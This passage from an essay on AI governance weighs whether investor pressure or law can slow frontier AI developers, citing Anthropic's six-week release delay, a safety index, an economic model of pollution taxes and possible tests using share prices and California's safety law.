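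This view can exaggerate how much shareholders decide. Investors often fail to stop disastrous decisions, as FTX's investors did, and they can't overrule the founders of Anthropic or Meta. If these companies rush, their founders have chosen to, perhaps because they want to win or because they think a less careful rival would win otherwise. Amodei announced his six-week delay soon after the listing, when a nervous chief executive would have had good reason to avoid bad news.

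Comparing companies by how they are funded doesn't clearly support the pessimistic view either. If investor pressure were the main cause of haste, Google DeepMind, which Alphabet can fund from advertising, should be more careful than developers that depend on outside investment. But in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index it got a C, the same as OpenAI and lower than Anthropic. The comparison can't settle the matter, because it covers only three companies and Alphabet has public shareholders of its own.

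### Law as the only rule for every competitor

Investors can influence only the companies that need their money. If Anthropic's funders demanded a three-month delay, Google and Meta could keep building with their own money, and so could a Chinese developer with domestic backers. A law can apply to every developer that sells in a country, whoever owns it. It would also remove the main drawback of caution, which is losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

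Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* that the two leading developers have also publicly called for constraints on the most advanced systems. But experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Smaller competitors might not be able to afford to follow rules that the largest companies help to write.

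Economic theory supports this view only in part. In Oehmke and Opp's model, a tax equal to the harm is enough to make a well-funded company choose the clean method. A company that is short of money stays too small under the tax alone, so the government has to subsidise it as well. The rich AI developers look like the first case, so a tax or a rule might be enough for them. But officials would need to know how much harm each model is likely to do, which nobody knows.

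Laws also apply only within a country's borders and take years to pass. Investors influence which laws pass, too. The partners of Andreessen Horowitz have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to keep AI regulation light, and pension funds could support the other side. What investors want therefore matters even to someone who believes that only law can change what AI companies build.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

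The most useful evidence would come from cases where investors offered a developer money it wanted, with a safety condition its managers didn't want. If the developer accepted the condition and kept to it, that would show that investors have real power. If it declined and raised the same sum elsewhere on the same financial terms, that would be strong evidence against the view that investors can change what AI companies build. Funds that have made such offers could publish the results without naming the company.

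Musk's lawsuit revealed what Microsoft's executives wanted from OpenAI in 2019. Similar private records from later backers of OpenAI and Anthropic could show whether any of them asked for a faster or slower release. Requests that managers refused would be especially informative because they would show what investors wanted but could not get.

A quicker test would be to compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies in the days around November 30, when it announced the six-week delay. If only Anthropic's shares fell, that would suggest that investors punish caution, at least when it surprises them. One announcement would be weak evidence, because investors also learned from it that the model's safeguards weren't ready. Studying several delays at different companies would give a better answer.

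A shortage of AI funding would test the theory about expensive capital. Developers might first cut their safety teams, just as the polluting companies put off cleaner production, or they might first cut their largest training runs. Spending figures by department would show which they cut first, but companies don't normally publish them.

The view that law can influence AI companies that investors can't is also testable. California's law on safety frameworks applies to large developers whether they rely on outside funding or their own profits. The view would gain support if Google and Meta changed their conduct under that law while investor pressure changed only Anthropic and OpenAI.
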